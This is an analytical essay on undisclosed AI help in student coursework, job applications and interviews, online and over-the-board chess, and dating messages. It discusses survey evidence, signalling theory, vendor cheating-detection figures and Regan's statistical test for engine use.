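A list experiment reduces students' fear of answering, but not their confusion about what the question means. Newton, like Nguyen and Goto, let students decide what counted as cheating, but also asked what they had done. One student had ChatGPT write an essay plan and called this "not cheating". Another, who has dyslexia, used it to turn research notes into a first draft, rewrote the draft, and called it cheating. A third said that asking it questions when stuck was cheating. Two students who did the same thing can therefore be counted differently.

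The 21.9% omits students who broke a rule without knowing it and may include scrupulous students who broke none. Chirikov stresses the omission, because respondents in his study had to recognise that their use was not allowed. Newton's comments suggest that some scrupulous students counted themselves as having broken a rule.

Part of the confusion comes from the rules. Chirikov says policies range from allowing AI throughout a course, including in exams, to banning it completely. *Did Alice Do Wrong? (2026)*, a survey of computing students in Canada and South Korea in autumn 2024, covered two universities that had no clear institution-wide rule and left the decision to each instructor, so a student taking four courses could face four policies. Software adds to the confusion because search engines now put an AI summary above their results, and a grammar checker may offer to rewrite a whole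 paragraph.

In Newton's survey, 85% of students agreed that they knew the rules, yet 9.4% of those he asked directly had used AI and could not say whether it was cheating. Newton suspects that the students' confidence is misplaced, as earlier research found with plagiarism. In the small survey behind *A Systematic AI Adoption Framework for Higher Education* (2026), 43.7% of students were unsure whether their AI use complied with the rules. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) describes British AI policies that do not work in practice, and finds that the most conscientious students suffer most from them.

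Chirikov recommends that departments write their own AI rules instead of following one university-wide policy, because good use of AI in a laboratory differs from good use in an essay. That seems right for teaching, but a single policy at each university would make cheating easier to count. With separate rules, national figures for "cheating with AI" will continue to combine different offences.

None of these figures directly measures undisclosed help, because students can also leave permitted use unmentioned. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* cites a small survey in which 71% of 94 law students said they do not indicate in their work when they have used AI. A survey of one faculty is weak evidence, but undisclosed help is very likely far more common than anything students would call cheating.

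### What happens to the meaning of a grade

Even a modest rate of cheating can devalue a top grade. Suppose 30 students in a class of 100 would earn an A unaided, and that nine students, no better or worse than the rest, secretly use an AI that always gets an A. About six of the nine would not have earned an A on their own. The class now has about 36 As, of which about one in six is undeserved. At Newton's rate of 22%, about one in three As would be undeserved.

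Grades have risen in courses where AI can do the work. In a separate working paper, Chirikov examined the marks of more than 500,000 students at a large Texas university between 2018 and 2025. Groves (2026) reports in *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* that the share of As in courses exposed to AI rose by 13 percentage points from its 2022 level, an increase of 30%. That implies a rise from about 43% to 56%. If AI caused the whole increase, nearly one in four of the recent As would have been a lower grade in 2022. But we can't tell from marks whether students hid the help, and some of these courses may have allowed it.

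The evidence mostly suggests that students who use AI learn less, even when their grades rise. In a working paper summarised by PPC Land, Stromberg, Lei and Wu followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. Generative AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut time spent on assignments by about a third, but scores in closed-book exams fell by 20%. According to FutureEd, another working paper from June 2026, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, found changes only in problems that are easy to hand to AI. These changes disappeared when someone supervised the students, so a general loss of interest in schoolwork is unlikely to explain them.

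There is less evidence of this kind from universities. The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’* reports that Serrano, a Brown University professor, gave one class an in-person exam, and the students showed only about half the knowledge they had appeared to have. This was one class in one term, and some students do worse in exam halls for reasons unrelated to AI.

A degree result combines many such marks, most of them for unsupervised work. In Newton's sample, essays and other written coursework made up 52% of the average student's assessment over the year, and unsupervised online exams made up another 27.5%. Everything else, including all exams invigilated in person, made up about a fifth.

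## Job applications and interviews

Employers can learn less than they used to from a degree earned mostly through unsupervised work, so more depends on the application and the interview. Applicants can get AI help with both. How much damage this does depends on why a well-written cover letter used to be informative.

### Why a signal stops working

A signal is an observable act from which others infer a hidden quality. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained that this inference is sound only if the signal is harder for less able people to send. A careful application letter can be such a signal, because someone who knows the job can quickly describe how they would do it, while someone who doesn't has to struggle or send something generic.

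Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer, any other worker is worth 1, and employers pay people what they expect them to be worth. The time and effort of writing a careful letter is equivalent to losing 0.5 in pay for an able worker and 1.5 for the others. If employers pay 2 to people who send a letter and 1 to people who don't, an able worker nets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 by writing one, more than the 1 they would get without it. A less able worker would net only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they do better to skip the letter and take 1. Only able workers therefore write letters, and employers are right to treat a letter as evidence of ability.

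AI then cuts the cost of a letter to 0.1 for everyone. If employers still paid 2 for a letter, a less able worker would net 1.9 by sending one, rather than 1 without it, so everyone sends one. Employers can no longer tell the two groups apart, and if the groups are the same size, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. After the cost of the letter, each worker nets 1.4, which is 0.1 less than before for the able and 0.4 more for the others. Workers still have to send the letter, because employers may assume that anyone who doesn't is worth only 1.

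Total gains rise in this example because people waste less effort on letters. But every worker in it gets hired. When several people apply for one job, losing the signal also means the wrong person may be hired.

An AI ban that employers cannot enforce makes things worse for honest applicants. Suppose all able workers obey it and half of the less able workers secretly use AI. Two-thirds of the letters then come from able workers, so applicants who send one earn about 1.67. An honest able worker nets 1.17 after the effort of writing, while a less able worker who cheats nets 1.57.

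Letters can remain a useful signal even when AI makes them easier to write. In the example, they do as long as the effort of writing one exceeds 1, the difference in pay, for less able workers. If AI cut the effort to 0.1 for able workers but only to 1.2 for the others, employers would learn as much as before and able workers would save effort. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) model the general case in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* and show that applicants' access to AI can either increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes.

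### Evidence from application letters

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where employers post small one-off jobs and freelancers apply with a short letter and a price. The data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, with budgets between $30 and $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a tool that writes the letter for them. Employers cannot see who used it, so this help is undisclosed even though the site provides it.

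The two economists had a language model score letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they fitted the job post. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored letters, and among those hired, workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average application took only about a minute and a half, so AI could disrupt the market by saving workers a little time on each one.

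Employers valued tailored cover letters less after ChatGPT was released. Before then, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting their price by $25.67. By spring and summer 2024, the equivalent price cut was only $14.85. Letters written with the site's AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all letters before ChatGPT, and a high score no longer predicted that the worker would do the job well.

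The paper simulates the market before ChatGPT with one change, which is that letters carry no information. In this simulation, the ablest fifth of workers get hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers have to choose by price and by visible facts such as reputation, which explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Abler workers tend to have higher costs and cannot always match the lowest prices, so they lose jobs. Pay falls by 5%, and employers end up about as well off as before because the lower prices make up for the weaker workers.

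The simulation probably goes further than the real market had by 2024, when a well-tailored letter still helped an applicant. AI has improved since then, so the market may have moved closer to the simulation. A bigger uncertainty is that Galdin and Silbert infer ability from the time workers spent and the prices they asked, rather than measuring it directly. Small jobs between strangers also depend more on the letter than most permanent jobs do.

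*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of the same site, also finds that employers now learn less from cover letters, but it finds no evidence that overall matching rates or wages have changed. An unchanged matching rate would be easy to reconcile with the simulation, because employers can hire the same number of people even if they hire different ones. Unchanged wages would be harder to reconcile with the simulation's 5% fall in pay.

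*Labor market signals* (2026) finds that AI improves weaker applicants' letters the most but does not get them more interviews, because it mainly improves standard passages that matter little. When recruiters learn about the AI use, they value good human-written letters more, but this helps honest writers only if recruiters can tell which letters people wrote.

### The 38.5% figure

Good answers in a live interview used to be much harder to fake than a good letter because candidates had to answer on the spot, but live interview aids have changed that. A widely repeated figure for how many candidates use these aids comes from *State of AI Interview Cheating in 2026* (Vijayvergiya, 2026), published by Fabric, which sells automated interviews with built-in cheating detection. Fabric's software flagged 38.5% of candidates in 19,368 interviews between July 2025 and January 2026.

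Others have repeated the number less carefully. The Interview Guys' *The State of Hiring Fraud 2026* (2026) states in its full headline that the candidates "are cheating", though they were only flagged. Glider AI, which also sells hiring software, presents the figure as its answer to how common AI cheating is.

Fabric counts a candidate as cheating if its software puts the probability of cheating above 40%, so a candidate with a 55% probability of being honest still counts as a cheat. If the probabilities are accurate, averaging them across all candidates would give a better estimate of the share who cheat than counting everyone above 40%.

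Fabric says it detects 85% of cheating but gives no false positive rate, which is the share of honest candidates that the software wrongly flags. Without that rate, the real amount of cheating could be almost anything. If *p* is the share of candidates who cheat and *q* is the false positive rate, then:

0.385 = 0.85*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)

If the software never flags an honest candidate, 45% of candidates cheat. That estimate falls to 28% if the software flags 20% of honest candidates, and to 15% if it flags 30%. A high false positive rate is quite possible, because the software looks for signs such as steady delays before answers and eyes that move as if reading, and honest people pause and look at their own notes. Fabric also advises employers to treat a perfect solution written without hesitation as suspicious, which is unfair to candidates who have practised.

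Fabric reports that cheating tripled between July and September 2025. Better cheating tools may explain the increase, but so could a change in the detector or in the mix of customers.

Even an accurate count might not apply to other interviews. Fabric's candidates are probably mostly in India, since it gives salaries in Indian rupees, and an AI interviews them. People seem to behave differently when a machine judges them. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants assessed by an AI used outside help, measured by pasted text, twice as often as those assessed by a human. Researchers at the University of Georgia found that job seekers were also more likely to exaggerate in recorded interviews that an AI would evaluate.

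To make the figure trustworthy, someone other than Fabric would have to test the software on mock interviews. They would randomly assign volunteers to use a tool such as Cluely or answer unaided, then publish the software's false positive and false negative rates at the 40% threshold. The volunteers should include nervous people and people speaking a second language. Estimating how common cheating is in general would also require a sample of ordinary interviews from many employers.

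### Other estimates

Surveys of candidates mostly give lower numbers. According to Prospects Luminate, a British source on graduate careers, one in ten students in a 2025 survey had used AI to complete online tests or during interviews. In a late-2024 survey of 3,290 candidates by the research firm Gartner (2025), 39% had used AI when applying, and 29% of those, or about 11% of all candidates, had used it to answer assessment questions. Some employers may have allowed this.

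Gartner also found that 6% of 3,000 candidates admitted to interview fraud, defined as posing as someone else or having someone pose as them. This figure excludes candidates who read out AI answers under their own names.

Companies that sell hiring products disagree about how common AI cheating is, often in ways that suit their business. GCheck's *The 2026 Trust in Hiring Report* (2026), based on a survey of 1,500 recent job seekers, says 27% of applicants used AI to generate answers during live interviews. GCheck sells candidate screening. The report also says a quarter of candidates now use AI avatars to conduct virtual job meetings, which is hard to believe and makes the 27% less convincing. By contrast, Hirevue's *Do Cheaters Prosper* (2025) infers that most candidates are not using ChatGPT to cheat. Hirevue sells the assessments that such cheating would undermine.

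Employers' reports are even harder to convert into a rate. Tech Times UK reports that 92% of employers in the ISE's 2026 survey had suspected or confirmed some kind of misconduct in recruitment, but that figure would include an employer that interviewed a thousand graduates and suspected only one.

It seems reasonable to guess that between one in ten and one in four candidates secretly use AI in remote tests and interviews. The lower figure comes from people admitting to misconduct, so it is probably too low, as self-reports were for students. Rates could well be higher in some groups. One Indian engineering student interviewed for *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026) thought AI cheating was routine in companies' online tests for campus recruitment.

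### How employers respond

Many employers ban AI in interviews. Goldman Sachs barred applicants to one of its programmes from using any external sources, including ChatGPT and Google's search engine, according to Burleigh (2025), in *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn*. In a 2026 survey by CoderPad, which sells coding-interview software, 34% of hiring leaders did not allow AI in interviews and assessments. Demir (2026), in *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration*, cites this figure but warns against treating a vendor's survey as a precise measure of the industry.

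Anthropic, which makes Claude, partly reversed its ban on AI in job applications. In May 2025 it still asked applicants not to use AI, including on a question about why they wanted to work there, because it wanted to "evaluate your non-AI-assisted communication skills", as Fortune (2025) reported. By July it had changed its rules. *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) asks applicants to write the first draft of their application themselves, then lets them refine it with Claude and use Claude to prepare for interviews. Applicants still may not use AI in take-home tests or live interviews unless Anthropic says otherwise.

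Anthropic's policy changed less than it sounds. The company no longer uses the application to judge unaided writing, and it could hardly enforce the ban on AI there anyway. It still bans AI where it wants to see how candidates think. The new rule about first drafts is just as hard to enforce, but applicants gain less by breaking it because everyone may now use AI to polish their text.

Some employers respond by making interviews harder. One of the Indian students described interviews as "a lot harder than what the actual job might be", and others faced algorithm puzzles they never expected to use at work. *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* argues that harder interviews demand more effort without restoring the link between interview performance and the job. In Spence's terms, a harder puzzle makes the signal harder for honest candidates to produce, while someone who secretly uses AI can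 still produce it with almost no effort.

Meeting candidates in person makes secret help much harder. Cisco and Google have brought back in-person interviews, partly to stop impersonation, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by The Decoder. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) reports that more than half of the employers in a survey by the software company Greenhouse have added an extra human interview. The extra round slows hiring, and travelling to an interview is a burden for candidates who live far away or already have a job.

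Relying on suspicion is cheaper but unfair to honest people. *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (Cawley, 2026) reports a survey in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they thought were AI. That figure counts recruiters, so it doesn't show how many candidates they wrongly rejected.

Other employers openly allow AI in interviews. The design company Canva now expects candidates for several kinds of engineering job to use tools such as Copilot, Cursor and Claude in technical interviews. Canva used to forbid these tools in interviews, but almost half of its frontend and backend engineers use one every day, according to its article *Yes You Can Use AI in Our Interviews*. Google disqualifies candidates it catches using AI secretly, but it is also testing an interview that permits an AI assistant for some junior and mid-level engineering jobs in the United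 States. Interviewers in the pilot grade "AI fluency", including how well candidates write prompts and debug code, according to *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews* (Shibu, 2026).

Letting candidates use AI openly removes the advantage that cheats have over people who obey a ban, but it works only if the interview still separates strong candidates from weak ones. *Four Years of GenAI* (2026) found that only 27% of the hiring professionals surveyed were confident that their practices could identify genuine skill. Some of them ask candidates to explain their work live, which one called "hard to fake, even with AI assistance". That may be too optimistic about remote interviews, since live AI aids are built to answer follow-up questions too. It is more plausible when the interview is in person or the interviewer can see the AI tool as the candidate uses it.

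Galdin suggests hiring a freelancer for the first 10% of a job before offering the full contract, according to the Tuck School of Business. A freelancer who secretly used AI during the trial would probably use it for the other 90% as well, so the trial would still show the employer what work to expect.

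## Chess

An employer who suspects secret help can't tell how much it improved a candidate's answers, because nobody knows what the candidate would have said alone. Chess offers much better data. Players write down every move in serious tournaments, and online platforms record the moves automatically. Regular players also have an Elo rating, a number that goes up when they win and down when they lose. If one player's rating is *Δ* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's average score per game should be

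1 / (1 + 10^(−*Δ*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76.

Chess engines also provide a standard for judging each move, because an analyst can compare any human move with the choice of a much stronger player. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (Regan, 2024) gives the free engine Stockfish 16 a rating of 3544, at a time when Magnus Carlsen was the only human rated above 2800. By the rating formula, a 2800 player would score one or two points in 100 games against it.

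*On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (Keren, 2026) reports that Chess.com, the largest online chess platform, has about 200 million members and closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair play rules.

### What a few engine moves are worth

A player who copies every move from an engine will win but be easy to catch. Daniel Keren, a computer scientist at the University of Haifa, studied how much a cheat gains from only a few engine moves per game. He had two copies of Stockfish, set to the same reduced strength, play each other. The paper's sample position uses a setting of 1500, the level of a solid club player. A third copy, at the maximum setting of 3190, monitored the game and could replace a limited number of White's moves.

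The helper decided when to step in as follows:

1. After each move by Black, it sampled ten moves that the weaker engine might play and ten that it might play itself.
2. It estimated White's expected score, between 0 and 1, after each of them.
3. If its own moves were better on average by more than a set threshold, it replaced White's move.

With three assists available, the best thresholds were 0.133 for the first, 0.147 for the second and 0.193 for the third, so the helper became more selective as it used them up. For comparison, Keren also had the helper step in at random moments.

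| Assisted moves per game | White's average score, random moments | White's average score, chosen moments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 |
| 5 | 0.585 | not tested |

Three well-timed moves raise White's average score from 0.51 to 0.84. Draws count as half a point, so this is not quite an 84% chance of winning. Under the rating formula, a player rated about 285 points above the opponent would expect the same score. One well-timed move helps more than five at random times, because the weaker engine finds a reasonable move in most positions anyway.

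Human cheats would probably gain less. Keren compared engine games with human games and found that people score about 0.08 less from equally good positions, because they make mistakes later. Subtracting that leaves a score of about 0.76 with three assisted moves, equivalent to a 200-point rating lead. He has not yet tested the method on people. The helper in the experiment also checked every position. Someone with a second screen at home or an accomplice in the audience can easily do the same, but a player who sneaks off to look at a phone has to guess which positions matter.

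### Regan's test

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed the best-known statistical test for engine help. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) recognises a procedure based on his work, with a quick screening followed by a full test.

In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, Regan compares the screening to flipping a coin 100 times, where "heads" is a move that matches the engine's first choice. A player rated about 2100 matches Stockfish 16 on about 50% of moves. This rate ranges only from 39% for a 1400 player to 61% for a 2800 player. The screening combines these matches with the average value lost on other moves, and converts the result to a scale on which honest players of any rating average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. Scores between 40 and 60 are normal. About one honest performance in 750 reaches 65, and about one in 30,000 reaches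 70.

The screening does not account for how hard a player's positions were. Someone whose opponents keep blundering will face many positions with one obvious move, and so will often match the engine. In 2023 a player rated in the 1400s had a screening score of 75 but won only four points from nine games. Regan uses the screening only to decide which players to examine more closely.

The full test takes hours of computing per game. It predicts how likely a player of a given rating is to choose each legal move. If *δᵢ* is the amount by which move *i* is worse than the best move, measured in pawns, then the probability of move *i* is

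*pᵢ* = *p₁*^*E*, where *E* = exp((*δᵢ*/*s*)^*c*)

Here *p₁* is the probability of the best move, and its value follows from the fact that all the probabilities add up to 1. The two main parameters describe the player's skill:

- *s*, or sensitivity, is lower for players who notice small differences between moves.
- *c*, or consistency, is higher for players who avoid big mistakes.

Suppose a position has three reasonable moves, the best one and two others that are worse by 0.1 and 0.4 pawns. With *s* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5, the model predicts that the player will choose them 65%, 31% and 4% of the time. Halving *s*, to represent a stronger player, changes these figures to 73%, 27% and less than 1%. A third parameter, *ev*, covers the 8–10% of positions that have several moves tied for best. The model uses no other information about chess, not even how the pieces move.

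Regan estimated these parameters for each rating level from in-person games played between 2010 and 2019. To test a player, he takes the parameters for that player's rating and adds up the values of *p₁* over all the relevant moves, which gives the expected number of matches with the engine. The z-score shows how far the player exceeded that number:

*z* = (actual matches − expected matches) / standard deviation

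A 2100 player might make 200 relevant moves in a nine-game tournament, and the model might predict 100 matches. If each move were an independent coin flip, the standard deviation would be about 7. Moves in the same game are not fully independent, so Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, lowers z-scores by 10–15%, which is about the same as using a standard deviation of 8. If the player had 132 matches, the z-score would then be (132 − 100)/8 = 4. The match rate would be 66%, which is higher than a typical 2800 player's.

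Regan calculates similar scores for the average value lost per move and for how often the player chooses any of several moves tied for best. Most often, the full test shows that a player with a suspicious screening score had easier positions than usual, and the z-score is normal.

### FIDE's thresholds and the problem of many players

FIDE's *FPL Regulations 2024* (2024) set a z-score threshold of 5.00 for in-person chess when the only evidence is statistical. About one in 3.5 million honest performances reaches this score. If there is other evidence, a z-score of 2.50 may support it. About one in 161 honest performances reaches that score. A score above the official threshold creates a presumption of cheating, according to FIDE (2024).

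A z-score of 4 occurs only once in 31,574 honest performances, but there are so many honest players that a threshold of 5 is not excessive. The 1-in-31,574 figure is the chance that an honest player gets such a score, not the chance that a player with that score is innocent. *Computer move?*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, confuses the two when it takes a threshold of 4.5 to mean a 1-in-300,000 chance that the player had no help.

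Regan estimates that notable in-person events produce about 100,000 performances a year, counting each player once per event. Even if every player were honest, about 100,000 / 31,574 ≈ 3 of those performances would score 4 or more. A threshold of 5 would produce about one false alarm every 35 years.

The share of flagged players who are honest also depends on how many players cheat. Regan thinks that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 players cheat in person, which would be 10 to 20 of the 100,000. If all of them scored above 4, the flagged players would include 10 to 20 cheats and about three honest people. If only a tenth of them did, most of the flagged players could be honest.

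Regan puts the rate of online cheating at about 1 in 50 for adults. The same 100,000 performances would then include 2,000 cheats, and the odds that a player with a score of 4 had cheated would be about 600 to 1. This assumes that the test catches every cheat. Regan argues that the odds stay the same even if it catches only a tenth of them, because a less sensitive test would also flag fewer honest players. That seems wrong, because the z-score is calibrated so that honest players exceed 4 at a fixed rate. The odds would therefore fall to about 60 to 1.

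Court decisions in sport often require "comfortable satisfaction", which Regan interprets as 99% to 99.9% confidence. FIDE's *Annex 6.8* (2022) sets the online threshold to give odds of about 1,000 to 1 against fair play, near the top of that range. It describes the in-person threshold of 5.00 as similarly placed.

The lower threshold of 2.50 is reasonable only because few honest players produce the other evidence. On its own, it would flag about 620 honest performances a year. But if ten honest players a year were found with a phone during a game, one of them would also score 2.50 or more only about once in 16 years. The other evidence also has to be relevant to cheating. Regan points out that green sneakers are rare too, but it would be absurd to count them against a player.

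Statistics can also show that somebody cheated without showing who. Regan imagines three players in a 500-player tournament who each score 3.54, a level that one honest player in 5,000 reaches. Chance would produce three such scores in about one tournament in 6,500, so somebody probably cheated, but no single score is high enough to convict anyone.

All these odds depend on honest players' scores following the bell curve, even at the extremes. Regan has checked this with millions of simulated trials. But Oxera cites a 2015 study by Barnes and Hernandez-Castro, who analysed 120,000 games from before 2005, when cheating with an engine was close to impossible. Regan's approach would have marked at least 92 of the players as suspicious, far more than chance should produce at a threshold of 4.5. Either Barnes and Hernandez-Castro's version of the test lacked some of Regan's corrections, or extreme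 scores are more common among honest players than the bell curve implies.

### Why sparse help escapes the test

The z-score increases with the number of extra matches, and a careful cheat adds very few. If the 2100 player from the earlier example uses an engine once in each of nine games, this adds at most nine matches and raises the z-score by at most 9/8, or about 1.1. Three assisted moves per game add at most 27 matches and raise it by at most about 3.4. The player's z-score would still be well below 5 on average, although three assisted moves per game are worth about 200 rating points by Keren's discounted figures.

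The score for average value lost should be more sensitive, because well-timed engine moves replace the player's worst mistakes. But a cheat can also play the engine's second or third choice, and doesn't have to cheat in every game.

Evidence builds up if a player keeps cheating over several tournaments, because the extra matches with the engine's moves grow in proportion to the number of games, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. At most nine extra matches per tournament would bring the average z-score to 5 after about 20 tournaments, and 27 would do so after two or three. It would take longer in practice, because winning raises the player's rating and therefore the expected number of matches. Errors in the rating also accumulate, and Regan warns that they can distort results over samples of 300 or more games.

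Testing only the games that look suspicious doesn't solve this. An analyst who tests only rounds 5 to 8 of a nine-round event because the player seems to have cheated in them must correct the result for all the other combinations of rounds the analyst could have picked. That correction may wipe out the evidence.

Strong players need the least help. Oxera notes that a top-level game may have only one or two moments when a player struggles to judge the options. Regan's test is poorly suited to catching someone who consults an engine only at those moments, and Regan says he accepted some loss of sensitivity to keep the model robust and easy to explain.

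Online platforms can also analyse players' behaviour, such as clicks, move times and switches to another window. If the moves and the behaviour each give an independent z-score of 3.5, the combined score is (3.5 + 3.5)/√2 ≈ 4.95. In-person tournaments can search players for devices. The grandmaster Igor Rausis admitted using a phone during a game in Strasbourg in 2019, and FIDE banned him for six years and took away his title.

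### Accusations without proof

In September 2022 Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the teenage grandmaster Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup and withdrew from the tournament. He later wrote that Niemann had "cheated more – and more recently – than he has publicly admitted". Regan's test did not find that Niemann had probably cheated in their game. Chess.com then published a 72-page report on Niemann, who in October sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million, alleging slander, libel and an unlawful boycott.

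The two sides settled in August 2023, and Chess.com let Niemann play on its site again, according to Keren. No court decided whether he had cheated against Carlsen. Niemann cannot clear himself with statistics either, because a player who used an engine once or twice would also be expected to have a normal z-score, so even an honest player in his position would remain under suspicion.

Young players are especially likely to be wrongly suspected of cheating because their ratings lag behind their strength. The problem became much worse when official ratings stood still during the pandemic. For teenagers, Regan's correction adds about 15 points for each month without a rating update, and less for those rated above 2000. He blames the lag for many unwarranted suspicions.

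Vladimir Kramnik, another former world champion, went further than Carlsen by repeatedly accusing other players in public. In 2024 he accused the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky of cheating in online chess. He also accused the Czech grandmaster David Navara. According to World Chess, Navara described the severe emotional effect of the accusations, and Naroditsky spoke openly about the strain. Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. Some social media users blamed Kramnik for the death, but FIDE announced no such finding.

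FIDE filed a complaint against Kramnik the following month. On 3 July 2026 its Ethics and Disciplinary Commission found him responsible for bullying, psychological abuse, false or unjustified public accusations and failing to cooperate with an investigation, among other violations. It dismissed several charges, including dishonesty and damage to FIDE's reputation. The commission banned him for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid service to chess, according to FIDE.

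Kramnik replied that FIDE was punishing him for "raising legitimate concerns". The commission objected that he had named people publicly without enough verification. FIDE's rules forbid reckless accusations but let players report suspicions privately to an arbiter. The commission did not rule on whether his method of finding cheats works, and said it could not assess the method properly because he had not fully disclosed it.

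When complaints are made privately, other players may never learn whether anyone looked into them. But FIDE is right to restrict public accusations, because even careful amateurs can easily fool themselves. Regan describes two common errors. An engine's preferred move changes as it searches, and an accuser may count a match if the engine ranked the player's move first at any point. Accusers also tend to calculate the probability of a run of moves only after noticing that it looks suspicious. With millions of games online, some honest players will have runs that look impossible.

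Kramnik has appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). He is also suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000.

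## Dating messages and professional work

Dating has no equivalent of the chess federation, which writes rules and punishes players who break them, and many clients never tell a consultant or designer whether they may use AI. Deception is therefore usually the main one of the three wrongs that hidden help can involve. Whether the help deceives someone depends on what that person was relying on. A match may treat a message as evidence of the sender's humour or interest, and a client may be paying for a particular person's judgement.

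### How senders and recipients see it

Lennart Ante, a professor at Constructor University in Germany, interviewed 45 dating app users for a study that appeared in 2026. Of these, 23 had used AI to help write profiles or messages, and 22 suspected or knew that a match had done so. He recruited them from English-language dating communities, mainly in the United States, Britain, Canada and parts of Europe, according to Constructor University's *Love at first prompt?*

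Most of the AI users did not think of themselves as cheats. One, who called herself "great in person but terrible at texting", said AI translated thoughts she already had. Ante calls this "prosthetic authenticity" because these users thought AI made them sound more like themselves. Others saw early dating as a numbers game and AI as a quick way to reach the first date, where the real conversation would start.

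Recipients of AI-assisted messages said they felt "violated", "duped" and "catfished", according to Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models*. Some began to test their matches, for example by making a typo to see whether the other person would copy it. The AI users worried that they would have to be as witty in person as they had been in the chat. One compared preparing for a date to cramming for an exam about a fake version of himself.

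The recipients in Ante's study had all noticed AI use or thought they had, so the study leaves out everyone who never suspected anything. Some of their suspicions may have been wrong, because people who write well can also send polished replies. The interviews show that users and recipients can disagree completely about the same kind of message, but they can't show how common each reaction is.

### Wording, invented interests and whole conversations

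Part of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of help as one. The mildest is help with wording. One of Ante's interviewees, a non-native English speaker, used AI so that matches would judge her personality instead of her phrasing. If a match cares about what she says, this is close to spelling correction. But another interviewee fell for the way a woman expressed herself, then learned that AI had scripted it. An assistant that writes someone's jokes can mislead a match in the same way.

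Inventing interests is worse, because a user who has never climbed and tells a keen climber "I love climbing too" is lying, whoever wrote the sentence. AI makes such lies easier because an assistant can fit a message to the match's profile in seconds. The Next Web's *AI is writing your date's messages* describes a woman in San Diego whose match seemed, on the phone, to be reading from a script a chatbot had written from her profile. An assistant may also add a detail the user never mentioned, and a user who sends it without checking is at least careless about the truth.

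Handing the whole conversation to an AI can mislead a match even if every statement in it is true. People who exchange messages for a week assume the other person is reading their messages and thinking about the answers. One feeling Ante describes is being "stupid" for having opened up emotionally to what turned out to be AI responses. The match has also learned almost nothing about how the user listens or responds, which is much of what early conversation is for.

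People seem to mind much less when AI only gives advice. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) interviewed people who had used AI for suggestions on personal communication. Most saw it as a sign of effort when someone else did the same. One participant, Kelly, almost cried when she discovered that her mother had asked AI how to talk to her. A few disagreed, and one called it a shortcut in building a relationship. The participants were probably more lenient because they used AI this way themselves, but asking AI how to approach a conversation is also different from letting it conduct the conversation.

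The effect of AI help also depends on the type of message. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) notes that earlier experiments consistently found that people rate the sender of a greeting, a thank-you or an apology as less warm when the message is labeled as AI-assisted. The paper suggests this is because AI help makes the message weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. It predicts no loss of warmth for messages that brag or blame, since these don't make the sender seem warm anyway. Compliments in a dating chat are much more like thanks than brags, so AI help should make them weaker evidence of warmth.

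### How common it is and whether recipients suspect it

Surveys suggest that a substantial minority of dating app users get AI help. Bitkom, a German industry association, polled 1,006 people in early 2025. Of those who used dating platforms, 19% had used AI-generated text to help phrase chat messages, according to The Star's *Is using AI in online dating helping or harming the search for love?* (2025). In a survey by the Kinsey Institute and Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, 26% of American singles had used AI for dating, about four times the share a year earlier, and 49% of Gen Z daters had. These American figures include choosing photos and writing profiles, so the share who send AI-written messages must be lower.

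Recipients rarely suspect it. Andras Molnar, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and his colleague Jiaqi Zhu ran two experiments with 647 and 654 American adults. Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, describes the method:

1. Each participant read a message, such as a thank-you email from a friend or, in the second experiment, a dating profile.
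2. The researchers told one group that the sender had written it, another that an AI chatbot had, and a third that it could be either. A fourth group learned nothing about its origin, as in ordinary life.
3. Participants rated the sender on traits such as sincerity, friendliness and trustworthiness.

People rated the sender much lower when they knew that AI had written the message. Those told nothing about its origin rated the sender as highly as those who knew that a person had written it. Even those told it could be either gave ratings much closer to those for human writing than to those for AI writing. In the second experiment, the lower ratings for AI users came entirely from the beliefs that the sender had made less mental effort and that the text reflected the sender's feelings less accurately.

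According to Molnar's summary for the University of Michigan, frequent AI users penalised known AI use slightly less, but they were no more suspicious when AI use wasn't mentioned. This weakens the defence that everyone now expects AI help. If recipients expected it, participants told nothing about AI use would have given lower ratings.

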